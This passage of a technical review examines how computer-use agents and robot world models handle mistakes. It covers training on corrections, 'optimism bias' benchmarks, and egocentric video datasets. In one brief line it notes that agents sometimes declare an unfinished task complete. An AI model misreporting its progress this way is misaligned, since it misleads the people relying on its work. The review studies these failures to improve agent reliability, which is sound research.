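| AgentNet, with 10% corrections of AI agents' mistakes | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| AI agents' runs, including 10% corrections of their mistakes | 22.1% | 21.4% |

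Corrections of AI agents' mistakes nearly doubled success after a mistake, while the same number of corrections of human mistakes barely helped. If this holds more widely, restoring the slips that tutorial makers cut would help an agent less than one might hope. People misclick and mistype, but they are less likely than agents to search for a menu that doesn't exist or to declare an unfinished task complete.

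The comparison doesn't prove that the origin of the mistakes made the difference. Bu and colleagues' system produced its corrections by exploring each task repeatedly and passing on advice from neighbouring attempts, so those corrections may be better examples. The test of success after a mistake also consists of AI agents' failures, which favours training on such failures, but the OSWorld score doesn't have this bias and it rose too.

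Adding more corrections to the training data can lower an agent's performance. With Bu and colleagues' own data, success on OSWorld was highest when corrections made up 10% of the training steps. When they made up 30%, success fell to 14.8%, lower than with no corrections. In some failures, their final model kept reconsidering its actions until it ran out of steps.

### Recoveries against clean runs

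Hu and colleagues came closest to making the missing comparison. They started Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, from states that followed a mistake and gave it hints about what had gone wrong. They kept only the runs that completed the task and deleted the hints, so the training examples show an agent detecting the mistake without hints. They trained one copy of the model on these examples and a second copy on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows.

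| Training | Notices its mistakes | Solves tasks from a clean start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 24.5% |

Training on recoveries helped considerably more than training on the same amount of clean data, even on tasks that began without a mistake. This is good evidence for the remedy claim, at least for a model that starts out weak. A teacher model supplied the recoveries that the base model couldn't produce, so some of the gain may come from the teacher's skill.

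After training, the model was much better at detecting mistakes but still rarely fixed them completely. When it started right after one of the base model's mistakes, it finished the task in at least one of three tries in 4.7% of cases, compared with 1.2% for the base model. Neither model finished any task when it started twenty or more steps after the mistake.

### Do the strongest agents still have the weakness?

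Reinforcement learning should reduce the problem, because the agent practises on its own mistakes. But according to *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026), an agent that has gone off course rarely finds the right actions by itself, so rewards are sparse and training is inefficient.

Hu and colleagues had GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 take over from states in their own failed runs, without telling them that anything was wrong. Claude noticed the mistake most often, in 44% of cases five steps after making it. The rate never exceeded 32% for GPT 5.5 or 19% for Kimi-K3. At their best takeover points, GPT 5.5 completed 25.5% of the tasks in at least one of three tries, Kimi-K3 23.1% and Claude 7.7%. Noticing the mistake helped only a little. The six agents in the test succeeded in 15.6% of runs where they recognised it, compared with 12.2% of runs where they didn't.

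From a clean start, GPT 5.5 solved 85% of the short tasks from which the workflows were built. The difference between 85% and 25.5% exaggerates the effect of a mistake, because the workflows are longer than those tasks and the 25.5% covers only workflows that GPT 5.5 had already failed. A better baseline would be its success rate on the same workflows when it starts from the last correct step.

The same selection makes it hard to judge what reinforcement learning has achieved. If training taught an agent to fix nine out of ten mistakes, the test would still include only the mistakes it didn't fix. Recoveries do occur elsewhere, such as in many successful runs by agents that type commands.

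Strong agents also cope fairly well with a weaker agent's mistakes. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation* took 142 OSWorld tasks that a weaker model had failed, had that model redo the first steps, and then had another agent take over. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 63.3% of the tasks and Kimi K2.5 finished 56.3%, compared with 18.9% for the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. Sonnet solves 72.1% of all OSWorld-Verified tasks from a clean start, and these 142 are probably harder than average, so the weaker model's first steps don't seem to have held Sonnet back much.

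An agent's own mistakes may be harder for it to recover from because whatever caused a mistake also keeps the agent from noticing it. The model that Hu and colleagues trained on recoveries solved only 24.5% of tasks from a clean start, while Kimi-K3 solved 66.9%. But when the models continued from right after Kimi-K3's mistakes, the recovery-trained model finished 16.6% of the tasks and Kimi-K3 finished 11.6%. Recovery training could explain this, but so could the two models overlooking different mistakes. Running the same test on the base model, without recovery training, would help separate these explanations.

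Long tasks remain difficult for the best agents. On OSWorld 2.0, where a typical task takes more than 300 tool calls, the leading scores in September 2026 were 77.7% with partial credit and 44.3% for complete success. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap between partial and complete success to early mistakes that persist in files and databases. But an agent that can't do one of the steps would show the same gap, however well it recovers from mistakes. Their test did not include the newer GPT-6 Astra.

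## Video prediction models that expect every action to succeed

An agent that recovers poorly could avoid some mistakes by predicting the outcome of an action before taking it. World models make these predictions, often as video. Some also output a value, a number that is higher when success is more likely or expected sooner. But if a model has learned mainly from successes, it may show a screw going in straight even when the planned movement would cross-thread it.

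### How a wrong prediction does harm

Developers use world models to test policies without a robot. If the model turns missed grasps into successful ones, a policy that works half the time can look as good as one that works 90% of the time.

A robot can also use a world model to choose between actions. Suppose it considers 20 proposals from a policy, of which 16 would work and 4 would fail, and carries out the one with the highest predicted value. The world model gives 0.9 to every proposal that would work and a low value to 90% of those that would fail. It gives the other 10% a value of 0.95, perhaps because dropping a cup early looks like a quick way to finish. The chance that at least one of the four bad proposals gets 0.95 is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The robot therefore fails 34% of the time, compared with 20% if it had just carried out the first proposal. With 100 proposals, 20 of them bad,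 it would fail 88% of the time, because a larger set is more likely to include a bad proposal that the model overrates.

*EmbodiedSkills* (2026) guards against such errors by comparing the forecasts of several independently trained predictors. This helps when the predictors make different errors, but it probably helps less when they were all trained on the same successes.

The third use is training policies. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a world model called Prophet that simulates the real world while a policy trains. The policy outputs a short series of movements, Prophet generates the resulting video, and the policy continues from the last frame. At the end, a vision-language model scores the whole video, and the score is the reward for reinforcement learning. If the video shows a cup rising although the gripper missed it, the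 reward trains the policy to repeat the movement that missed.

### MiraBench's test for optimism

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen et al., 2026) calls this error "optimism bias" and defines it as the share of failing actions for which a model predicts success. The benchmark starts from a recorded success, keeps the first image and changes the robot's movements in one of six ways: weakening the grip, opening the hand during transport, letting the hand run ahead of the arm, shaking the arm during contact, tilting the wrist, or making the arm overshoot the object. Models that take text instead of movements receive a description of the same fault, such as a robot letting go of an apple before it reaches the crate.

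The researchers tested 12 model configurations, including robot world models and general video generators. The share of failures that a model preserved ranged from 12.8% to 87.2%.

In one example from a related test of whether models follow instructions, a robot was recorded trying and failing to lift a milk carton. Wan2.2, a general video generator, was given the first image and an instruction that included the failed lift, but it generated a video of the robot grasping and lifting the carton. An automatic check found no visual faults in the objects in any of 16 frames, so a filter for bad-looking video would have let this one through. One example can't show whether Wan2.2 was biased towards success or just handled the end of the instruction badly.

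The scores are harder to interpret than the definition suggests because the automatic test doesn't check for success. It compares seven late frames of the model's video for the altered movements with its video for the unaltered ones, and counts the model as biased if the object is in about the same place in most of them. A model that shows the robot achieving nothing in either video would therefore count as optimistic. The larger version of DreamDojo, a robot world model, completed only 18% of ordinary tasks but counted as biased in 87% of cases, so it was probably ignoring the movements more often than predicting success.

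Wan2.1, which had the best score, has the opposite problem. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can look unbiased because it can't generate a successful attempt. Their human ratings don't resolve this, since one table lists Wan2.1's bias rate as 50% and another as 3.4%.

MiraBench also assumed that every altered action would fail, without carrying any of them out. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same six kinds of change to a simulated robot arm's actions and ran them. Of 1,680 altered attempts, 1,196 (71%) still succeeded. A weakened grip caused no failures at a severity of 0.4 but 40 failures in 56 attempts at 0.6, and MiraBench uses 0.5. The two studies use different robots, so their severity scales may not match, but some of MiraBench's "optimistic" predictions may be correct.

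### Repairing a model with altered successes

Xu and colleagues examined four released models from two families, Cosmos Policy and Ctrl-World. For one of them, freezing the robot, reversing the order of its movements or opening both grippers changed the predicted value by less than 0.01. They tried to repair the other three with a method called CureWM:

1. Take a successful demonstration and alter the movements from a certain moment on, at several severities.
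2. Carry out each altered version and record whether it succeeds.
3. Add these "counterfactual replays", both failures and successes, to the original training data.
4. Continue training the released model with its original objective. If the model predicts values, the target for a failure is zero.

The main test used LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The original data contained 2,000 recordings, including 300 failures, so the released model had already been trained on some failures. CureWM added 242 failures and 580 successes, all from one group of tasks, LIBERO-Goal. The table compares the repaired model with one that received the same amount of further training on the original data.

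| Task group | Optimism | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

Optimism here is the share of actual failures to which the model gave a value above 0.5. It ranged from 30% to 43% on LIBERO-Goal across four separately trained repaired models. Low optimism is easy to achieve, because a useless model that gives every action 0.1 would score 0%.

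AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Before the repair, the model's values did not predict which altered attempts on LIBERO-Goal would fail. After the repair, the model still ranked the failure above the success in about one pair in four.

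The repair also partly worked on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down. The repaired model made success-like predictions for 10 of 30 failing actions, compared with 27 of 30 for a model trained further on successes alone. The repaired model had 145 training recordings and the other had 31, so some of the improvement may come from having more data.

### What the repair did not fix

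The repaired model rejected more actions that would have worked. The false alarm rate, the share of successes given a value of 0.5 or less, rose from 31% to 38% on LIBERO-Goal. For tilted wrists it rose from 35% to 68%, so the model seems to have learned in part to assign low values to any tilted wrist.

Suppose a robot uses the repaired model to check 1,000 proposed actions, of which 970 would work. At the rates for LIBERO-Goal, the model would correctly reject about 21 of the 30 bad actions and wrongly reject about 369 good ones. Only about 5% of its rejections would be correct, and a robot that stopped at every rejection would get little done. The rates come from altered attempts, so the model might wrongly reject fewer ordinary successes.

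On LIBERO-10, a harder group of longer tasks, the repaired model was still close to guessing. Its optimism was only 2.5%, but it also rejected 99% of the successes. This may be partly due to how the model defines value. The target for a success shrinks by 1% for each remaining step, so it falls below 0.5 when 69 or more steps are left. This would explain the low values but not the poor ranking. The model also evaluates only 16 actions at a time, and in a long task the consequences of a mistake may appear after those 16.

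Training the model on one kind of mistake didn't reliably improve its predictions about others. When Xu and colleagues left tilted wrists out of the added data, the model's optimism about them fell slightly in one set of failures but rose from 58% to 70% in another. On the real robot, repairing the model for the cup task did not clearly help with picking up a cube. A model repaired with examples of dropped cups may therefore be as wrong as before about crooked screws.

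Better predictions also didn't lead to better control. Across the four LIBERO groups, the repaired model completed 96.6% of tasks and the comparison model 96.8%. Such high rates leave little room for improvement, but performance clearly dropped in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. After 5,000 training steps on altered grasps, successful attempts fell from 28 to 17 out of 30 for opening a drawer, and from 30 to 23 for closing a double door. Longer training reversed most of this loss.

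Cosmos Policy uses one network to predict outcomes and choose actions, so training on a failed replay can also teach it to repeat the failing movements. When Xu and colleagues switched off action training for failed replays, success rose to 20 of 30 and 30 of 30. Policies in general face this problem of learning from failures without copying them. The researchers also let the model choose the best of several proposed actions, where better value estimates should help most, but found no statistically established benefit. They didn't test whether the repaired model ranks policies more accurately.

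### Why pairs of attempts teach more

The original LIBERO data contained 300 failures, but the model trained on that data didn't distinguish success from failure. Repeating those failures more often in training lowered optimism only from 79.5% to 78.3%. To test whether the kind of failure matters, Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 new failures by the robot's own policy and another on 140 altered versions of successful demonstrations. Both models also trained on the same 580 successful replays, for the same number of steps.

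| Added failures | Value of failing actions | Value of successful actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data only) | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| New policy failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| Altered successes | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The new policy failures lowered the values of good and bad actions by similar amounts, so the model didn't get much better at distinguishing them. The altered successes mostly lowered the values of actions that fail.

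If the training data show only one action for each situation, a model can predict every recorded outcome from the situation alone. For example, if the policy usually fails when a cup is close to the edge of the table, the model can learn to predict failure for such cups without learning anything about how the gripper should move.

A pair of attempts from the same situation, one successful and one failed, rules out this shortcut. A model that ignores the action has to give both attempts the same probability of success, p. The usual logarithmic loss on the pair is then −log p − log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5, where it is 2 log 2, or about 1.39. A model that uses the action can give the successful attempt a 0.9 probability of success and the failed one 0.1, which lowers the loss to about 0.21, so training pushes the model to use the action.

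The experiment fits this argument but doesn't prove it. About half of the policy failures also had a successful counterpart from the same starting position, but the movements differed from the first step, so the two attempts soon led to different situations. The two sets of failures also differed in type and timing. The test consisted of altered successes, which favours the model trained on them.

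Checking the outcomes also matters. When Xu and colleagues labelled every altered attempt as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded, the gap on held-out attempts was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for the full method.

A retry in unedited video shows a failure and a success under nearly the same conditions. For example, someone drives a screw in crooked, backs it out, then drives it in straight, using the same hole. If an editor cuts the first attempt, the video loses both the failure and the comparison that shows how the screw's angle affects the result. A world model may not be able to use this comparison, though, because video doesn't record the exact movements and the first attempt may have slightly damaged the hole.

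### Evidence from Prophet

The world model Prophet is a reason to doubt that such models always predict success. Policies trained inside it succeeded more often afterwards, with gains of 5–17% on public benchmarks and 24–30% on real robots. Zhang and colleagues score a group of attempts and reinforce those that did better than the others. If Prophet had shown a success every time, all the scores would have been the same and the policy would have had nothing to learn from. So it must have generated some attempts that were worse than others, and those differences must have at least partly matched reality, since the policies also improved on real robots.

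These gains don't show how often Prophet was too optimistic. A policy can improve with a world model that misses many failures, as long as good movements score higher on average. Zhang and colleagues say that earlier robot world models struggle to generate realistic failures.

Prophet trained on large and varied collections of robot recordings before it adapted to each new setting with a few examples. Even if those examples were all successes, a model trained this way might generate a believable missed grasp, because it could have learned from the earlier recordings what happens to an object that the gripper doesn't hold. The altered LIBERO attempts also differ from what a policy would normally propose, and a model may be more accurate on ordinary proposals than on deliberately spoiled ones.

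### Web video or robot demonstrations

Many world models learn from general video first and from robot recordings later, so either could be the source of the bias. MiraBench includes models at different stages:

| Model | Further training on the GR-1 robot | Completes ordinary tasks | Preserves failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | No | 58.0% | 87.2% |
| Wan2.2 | No | 92.0% | 56.4% |
| DreamDojo, smaller | No | 14.0% | 48.7% |
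| DreamDojo, smaller | Yes | 92.0% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, larger | No | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo, larger | Yes | 92.0% | 12.8% |

According to Yang and colleagues, the Wan models were trained on internet-scale video with no robot manipulation data. Wan2.2 still didn't preserve 44% of the failures, and its video showed the milk carton being lifted. Robot demonstrations therefore can't be the only source of the problem. But this doesn't show that editing causes it, because people in unedited video also lift most of the cartons they reach for.

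Robot demonstrations may make the bias worse. After further training on recordings of GR-1, a humanoid robot, the smaller DreamDojo model completed far more ordinary tasks but preserved only half as many failures. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of failures in those recordings. The larger model preserved as many failures as before, but that number was already low. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test videos per model, so the smaller model's decline amounts to about ten videos. Wan's scores are hard to compare with DreamDojo's, because the instructions for Wan describe the fault in words, while DreamDojo must infer it from joint movements.

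The 80% optimism that Xu and colleagues found on LIBERO-Goal is a different case because it concerns predicted values, which ordinary web video doesn't include. Cosmos Policy must have learned to assign values from robot recordings, even if web video shaped how it represents the scene. Web video may have influenced its predicted images more. On the first 231 test failures, the released model's images looked like successes 58% of the time, and its values were too high 71% of the time. The repair lowered the rate of overly high values to 28%, but the rate of images that looked like successes fell only to 45%.

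## What raw first-person recordings contain

If editing removes slips, developers could train on unedited footage instead. The main candidate is egocentric video, which people record from their own point of view, usually with a head-mounted camera. If someone assembling a table drives a screw in crooked, the video would also show them pausing, backing the screw out and trying again, because the camera keeps running. Companies now collect this kind of video on a large scale to train robots.

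Competent people may make few mistakes for a camera to record, and the footage passes through checks and filters before anyone trains on it. So whether raw recordings contain the recoveries missing from edited video depends on who was recorded, what they were asked to do and what happened to the footage afterwards.

### From kitchens to construction sites

*HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) compares the size and setting of about a dozen datasets, and *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (Loginova and Keller, 2026) reviews those in which annotators have labelled mistakes. The hour counts below come from these two papers.

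| Dataset | Hours | What people were recorded doing | Origin of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D | 3,670 | Daily life in nine countries | Natural |
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | 100 | Unscripted cooking in their own kitchens | Natural |
| EgoDex | 829 | 194 instructed tabletop tasks | Natural |
| HubEgo-100K, first release | 10,124 | Their own paid work, unscripted | Natural |
| HoloAssist | 166 | 20 tasks under guidance | Natural |
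| Assembly101 | 167 | Assembling toys at a laboratory desk | Natural |
| CaptainCook4D | 94.5 | 24 recipes | Mostly staged |
| EgoPER | 28 | 5 recipes | Probably staged |
| EgoOops | 6.8 | 5 tasks, such as wiring a circuit | Mostly staged |

Neither paper gives a mistake rate for any of the first four datasets, which make up 97% of these hours. The closest thing to a count of natural mistakes in ordinary activity comes from Ego-Exo4D, a collection of skilled activities such as cooking and bicycle repair. Loginova and Keller list 852 of its videos, about 30 hours, in which annotators named each step. Only 17 steps are labeled "Mistake", or one for every 50 videos. The true number is probably higher, because the annotators' main job was to name the steps, and a small slip that the person quickly corrects is easy to miss.

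EgoDex episodes are short, which leaves little time for mistakes and recoveries. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prepared 777 hours of EgoDex for robot training in *ACE-Ego-0*, divided into 327,317 episodes that average 8.5 seconds each. That is enough time to miss a cup and reach for it again, but probably not enough to cross-thread a screw, notice, back it out and start over.

HubEgo-100K comes closer to continuous video of ordinary work. Its 12,227 contributors wear a phone on their heads and record a named task, such as sewing or wiring, in their own workplace or home, without a script. Most of them are doing a job they know well, so they presumably make fewer mistakes than someone putting together their first table. But some of the footage probably starts with something already damaged, as online repair videos do. The dataset includes 818 hours of repair and maintenance and 480 hours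 of taking things apart.

The slips would be hard to find by searching the annotations. A model wrote one description per episode, averaging 7.4 words, and half the episodes last longer than 4.9 minutes. One description reads "Machine-sew and overlock sleeveless top seams". If the thread snapped twice, a description that short would probably not mention it.

### Datasets built around mistakes

Loginova and Keller drew 25 videos each from four of the datasets with mistake labels, and five raters judged whether the marked mistakes were consequential. A mistake counted as consequential if, left uncorrected, it would plausibly change the outcome, spoil a later step or leave something in the wrong state.

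| Dataset | Steps in the 25 videos | Marked as mistakes | Judged consequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoPER | 358 | 37% | 51% |
| EgoOops | 302 | 29% | 72% |
| Assembly101 | 409 | 41% | 65% |
| CaptainCook4D | 370 | 52% | 74% |

These rates are much too high to use as estimates for ordinary work. Loginova and Keller sampled only videos with at least one marked mistake, so the rates don't describe the full datasets. If half the videos in a dataset had no marked mistakes and were about as long as the rest, its overall rate would be about half as high. In three of the four datasets, most of the mistakes were also probably planned.

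The counts are also a poor measure of recoveries. EgoPER, EgoOops and one set of labels for Assembly101 treat a correction as a type of error, so some steps marked as mistakes may be recoveries. CaptainCook4D has the most marked mistakes, but its categories, such as wrong quantities, wrong temperatures and missing steps, don't include corrections.

In one CaptainCook4D video, the recipe calls for a six-ounce ramekin, but the person greases a large bowl instead. The same bowl appears in every later step, yet the annotations still label it a ramekin and mark those steps as correct. An agent could learn from this video what a wrong choice looks like, but not how to correct it, because the person never does.

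Staged mistakes also don't show how people discover what went wrong. Someone who has agreed to put the batteries in backwards already knows why the motor won't turn. EgoOops includes corrections, and one of its electronics videos shows this mistake and its repair. But the person may go straight to the battery box, whereas someone who was puzzled might check the switch first.

Assembly101 is probably the best of these datasets for natural recoveries. People had to finish the toy, so they usually had to remove a part they had put in the wrong place. Loginova and Keller note that people rarely skipped steps entirely but repeatedly attached and detached parts. This resembles the crooked screw, although mistakes are easier to undo in plastic toys than in wood.

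Participants in HoloAssist worked under an instructor's guidance, and the labels include spoken interventions, some of which are corrections. When the instructor points out a mistake, the video shows how to fix it but not how to notice it without help.

### Mistakes written by a language model

Because real mistakes are hard to collect, Loginova and Keller built PIE-V, a system that adds artificial ones to recordings of competent work. They used 50 Ego-Exo4D videos covering 17 tasks. A planning program chooses where a mistake happens and what kind it is: a missing step, an extra step, a swapped order, a substituted step or a step done wrongly. It also chooses whether the person notices and what they do about it. A language model rewrites the list of steps to match, and a second model checks that the new sequence still makes sense. A video generator then produces the altered moments, and the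 system splices them into the original recording.

The program is more likely to put mistakes in demanding steps. It gives each step a load between 0 and 1, based on its duration and the complexity of its description, and weights the step by

(0.15 + 0.85 × load) × m,

where m is about 0.70 early in the task, 1.33 in the middle and 0.98 near the end. The most demanding step in the middle of a task is therefore about 13 times as likely to be chosen as the easiest step near the start, before the program applies rules that exclude impossible edits.

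PIE-V inserted 102 mistakes and 27 corrections. Loginova and Keller set the chances of noticing a mistake by hand, guided by psychological research on human error. For example, a step with the highest load lowers the chance of noticing by a quarter. Different assumptions would have produced a different number of corrections, so these counts don't show that people correct about a quarter of their mistakes.

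In the best version, the raters judged 89% of the marked mistakes consequential, more than in any of the four real datasets. They rated how plausible it was that a person would make the mistakes at 3.4 out of 5 on average, compared with about 3.7 for three of the real datasets and 2.7 for the fourth, EgoPER.

The benchmark is designed to test whether models can detect mistakes and check a finished procedure, and it can do this even if the video isn't physically exact. Video used to teach a robot to recover would need to be more physically accurate. If the video generator's training data contains few examples of someone freeing a cross-threaded screw, the generator has little to base the movement on, and a robot could learn a repair that looks right but doesn't work. Loginova and Keller's raters scored how natural the video looked, and nobody carried out the generated repairs.

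### What workers record and buyers accept

Paid recording brings back some of the selection that raw video was supposed to avoid. According to The Business Times' *Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time*, workers in South-east Asia film themselves chopping vegetables, packing boxes or assembling laptops, and data firms sell the footage to robotics companies. The Jakarta firm MyRobin tells workers to keep their hands in view and switch the camera off during breaks. It then checks the recordings for defects such as poor lighting, hidden hands and idle time, and may reject a recording and require a new one.

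These rules aren't aimed at mistakes, but recordings of mistakes may break them. A worker who stops to work out why a screw is stuck may look idle, and one who drops a part may lean out of the picture to find it. If workers learn that such recordings are rejected, they have a reason to choose tasks they do well and to start again after a bad beginning. This is a guess about incentives, and measuring the effect would require comparing accepted and rejected footage.

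Buyers seem to want some mistakes. The Business Times reports that they look for variety in people, places, lighting, tools and kinds of mistakes, but it doesn't say how many buyers ask for this or whether they pay extra. The start-up Memories.ai described requests for more workplaces, tasks and camera angles, including close views from the wrist (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). A wrist camera could still help with recoveries, since it can show exactly when a hand touches an object.

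Albert Causo, who runs the Singapore firm Hand Plus Robotics, argued in The Business Times that an hour of raw egocentric video may contain five minutes of usable footage or less. In his view, vision mostly helps a robot locate an object, approach it and check whether the task is done, and much of the rest depends on touch. His estimate therefore doesn't measure how much fumbling gets thrown away. This is one executive's estimate, and other firms may find more of their footage useful.

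The price of raw footage has fallen within a year from about $6–10 an hour to $2–3, according to Manish Agarwal, whose company supplies such data. If Causo is right, a usable hour costs at least $24–36 before anyone labels it. At these prices, a supplier can hardly afford to have people watch every recording for interesting mistakes. Automatic search may make finding them cheaper. Memories.ai says its network recorded more than a million hours in its first month of testing. It generates descriptions tied to particular moments, so a developer could search for a dropped cup and find it if the model that wrote the descriptions recognised the drop.

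Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that AI companies were already paying video creators $1 to $4 a minute for unpublished footage. That is $60 to $240 an hour, at least 20 times the recent price of raw egocentric video. Such footage could include the failed first takes that tutorials leave out. However, the companies valued it for being unique, since their competitors couldn't download it, so an unused shot of a beach could qualify as easily as a failed repair.

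Recording people at work also raises questions of consent. Amirian and colleagues say that every contributor agreed to have their recordings used to train AI, and that they removed segments in which software detected children, other people's faces or private documents. Shao points out that recordings can capture coworkers and passers-by, who may not have consented. Unedited footage also shows a worker's mistakes to whoever reviews it, possibly their employer, so workers may have good reason to delete the moments that a robot could learn from.

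### What the filters remove

Amirian and colleagues run all of their footage through automatic filters. A vision-language model divides each recording into segments and keeps only those in which the contributor's hands are doing the named task. Other models detect hands in one frame per second, and the system cuts every long stretch without them. The models estimate that 96.9% of the remaining footage is on task.

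The model determines whether a recovery counts as part of the task. Backing out a crooked screw probably counts, because the hands are still working on the table. Looking through a drawer for a replacement might not, and staring at the table with both hands in one's lap almost certainly doesn't. The published footage also has no sound, so developers can't use the clatter of a dropped part to help find slips.

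These cuts do less harm than the jump cuts in a tutorial because the catalogue lists where each episode starts and ends within its original recording. If one episode ends at 300 seconds and the next starts at 340, a developer knows that 40 seconds are missing and can avoid treating the frames on either side of the gap as consecutive. But the release doesn't include the removed footage, so outsiders can't check how many slips were in it.

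Li and colleagues filter more heavily. They drop clips shorter than 4 seconds or longer than 30, and keep only clips whose written description contains a handling verb and an object. Software then reconstructs the hands' movement in 3D. They discard episodes in which neither hand moves much, and those with sudden jumps in more than 5% of frames. The last filter is meant to catch tracking errors, but a quick grab for a falling cup could look similar.

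Only 217 hours of Ego4D remain, about 6% of the original. They consist of 948,683 episodes, averaging about 0.8 seconds each. EPIC-KITCHENS episodes average about 1.6 seconds. Li and colleagues' 4-second minimum applies to clips at an earlier stage, and the hand tracking probably breaks these clips into shorter pieces.

Such short episodes can still contain part of a recovery. A second of someone turning a tilted screw backwards is a usable example for behaviour cloning, but it doesn't show how the screw became tilted or whether turning it back helped. The missing information matters for a world model, and for an agent that has to remember which repair it has already tried.

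The developers have good reasons for filtering. Amirian and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Long and colleagues trained a robot policy on robot data together with Ego4D. The policy did worse with the raw clips than with robot data alone. When Long and colleagues removed shaky footage and clips without visible hands, leaving 975 of 3,976 hours, the policy did better than with robot data alone. The differences were only one to two percentage points, but they suggest that adding unfiltered video isn't a good way to make a robot more robust.

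The filters may well remove slips more often than clean work. People who drop a screw tend to look down quickly, which shakes a head-mounted camera, and then reach out of view. Long and colleagues, or anyone else with the raw video, could measure the effect by marking the slips in a random sample and counting how many pass each filter.

### What the scaling studies measure

Several groups have tested whether more egocentric video makes robots better. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran an unusually controlled test. It kept the robot data fixed and trained two types of model on between 1% and 100% of 1,853 hours of human video, selected from about 18,000 raw hours. One type adapts a vision-language model to produce actions, and the other, called a world-action model, predicts future video and actions together.

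Yuan and colleagues mainly measure how far each model's predicted wrist movements are from those in robot recordings not used for training. Using 100% of the human video instead of 1% reduced this error by about 20% on recordings from a real two-armed robot, and by 10–15% on simulated ones. But the measure covers only the situations that occur in those recordings, which they describe as high-quality. In the two-state model, it relates mainly to how often the robot slips while on course and gives little information about its chance of getting back.

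The robots also attempted tasks in a simulated kitchen. With all the human video instead of 1%, the success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the first type of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the second. Each rate comes from 240 attempts, so either increase could be due to chance, though both types of model improved. Like other overall success rates, these don't distinguish better recovery from fewer mistakes.

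More human video improved predictions of where the wrist should go, but did not consistently improve predictions of how it should rotate or what the fingers should do. Freeing the crooked screw depends on rotation and grip, so more video may not help much with that task. Yuan and colleagues suspect that differences between human and robot hands, along with errors in tracking the hands, limit what the models can learn.

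In one comparison, they trained some models on whole, uncut recordings and others on clips that each show a complete action with a clear goal and a visible end. The clips gave lower errors for both types of model on both robots. This is evidence for dividing up long recordings, but it doesn't show that recoveries are useless, because predicting the movements in good demonstrations hardly requires them. An attempt abandoned halfway has no visible end, so selecting clips this way may remove the failed first tries that precede retries.

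Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found a larger gain in *Zeva-Ego*. Training on 10,000 hours of egocentric video raised their policy's success rate on a set of simulated two-armed tasks from 63.8% to 75.3%, about the same rate as after 2,000 hours of robot demonstrations. This gain again combines fewer mistakes with better recoveries.

Huang and colleagues also let a robot attempt the same task several times, and its success rate rose from 58% on the first attempt to 89% on the fourth. They attribute this improvement, which looks more like learning to retry, to a separate memory in which the robot stores its actions and their results. The policy's weights stayed the same, and the information about the earlier attempts came from the robot's own experience.

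Human video may make robots more robust even if it contains no obvious mistakes. For a cube-sweeping task, Li and colleagues plotted the positions of the right hand in 34 robot demonstrations and 419 human episodes. The human hands covered an area almost five times as large. Some of that is because there were more human episodes, but the wider spread may help a policy learn to correct small deviations, as Simchowitz and colleagues describe.

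Researchers could fairly easily use Yuan and colleagues' models to test whether the discarded footage matters for recovery. One set is already trained on whole recordings and the other on selected clips, so the test would only require starting both just after the same slips and comparing how often they finish the task. If the models trained on whole recordings do better, despite their larger prediction errors, the clips probably leave out something useful. If they do no better, the recordings may contain too few recoveries, or the models may be unable to use recoveries made by human hands.

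## Whether human recoveries can teach a robot to recover

A person who feels a screw going in crooked can roll it back between thumb and fingertips without letting go. A robot with a two-fingered gripper has to turn its whole wrist, and at the end of the wrist's range it may have to let go, turn back and grip the screw again. It could drop the screw each time it does this. So even footage with every recovery intact may show movements the robot can't make and leave out some that it needs.

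Converting hand movements into gripper movements can work very well for clean attempts. In *HumanEgo* (2026), robots learned four tasks from minutes of egocentric video, without robot data, and succeeded in 92.5% of trials. The method turns the thumb and index finger into the two sides of a gripper that is either open or closed. It estimates the object's position once and then assumes that a held object moves with the hand. That assumption fails if the object slips, or if the person regrips it or turns it in their hand, as happens in many recoveries.

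Another obstacle is that video doesn't record force. According to *Human-as-Humanoid* (2026), loosening a cap or a light bulb depends on contact force, friction and the exact position of the fingertips. Backing out a screw is a similar task. *RLHND* (2026) tries to estimate contact and force from ordinary video. It also reports that existing hand trackers' estimates of the same hand's size vary by about 8 mm within a single video. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) points out that accurate hand poses aren't enough if the reconstructed hand and object don't fit together, for instance if the fingers appear to turn a screw they aren't touching.

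### What poor hand labels and the motion gap cost

*What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* measured how much such problems reduce success. Its 532 egocentric cooking videos show natural movements, as internet video does, but four or five other cameras also filmed each scene, which let the researchers triangulate the right hand's position. They trained policies on these videos together with 150 robot demonstrations for each of six tasks, such as stacking and pouring.

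| Training data | Average success |
|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations only | 12.0% |
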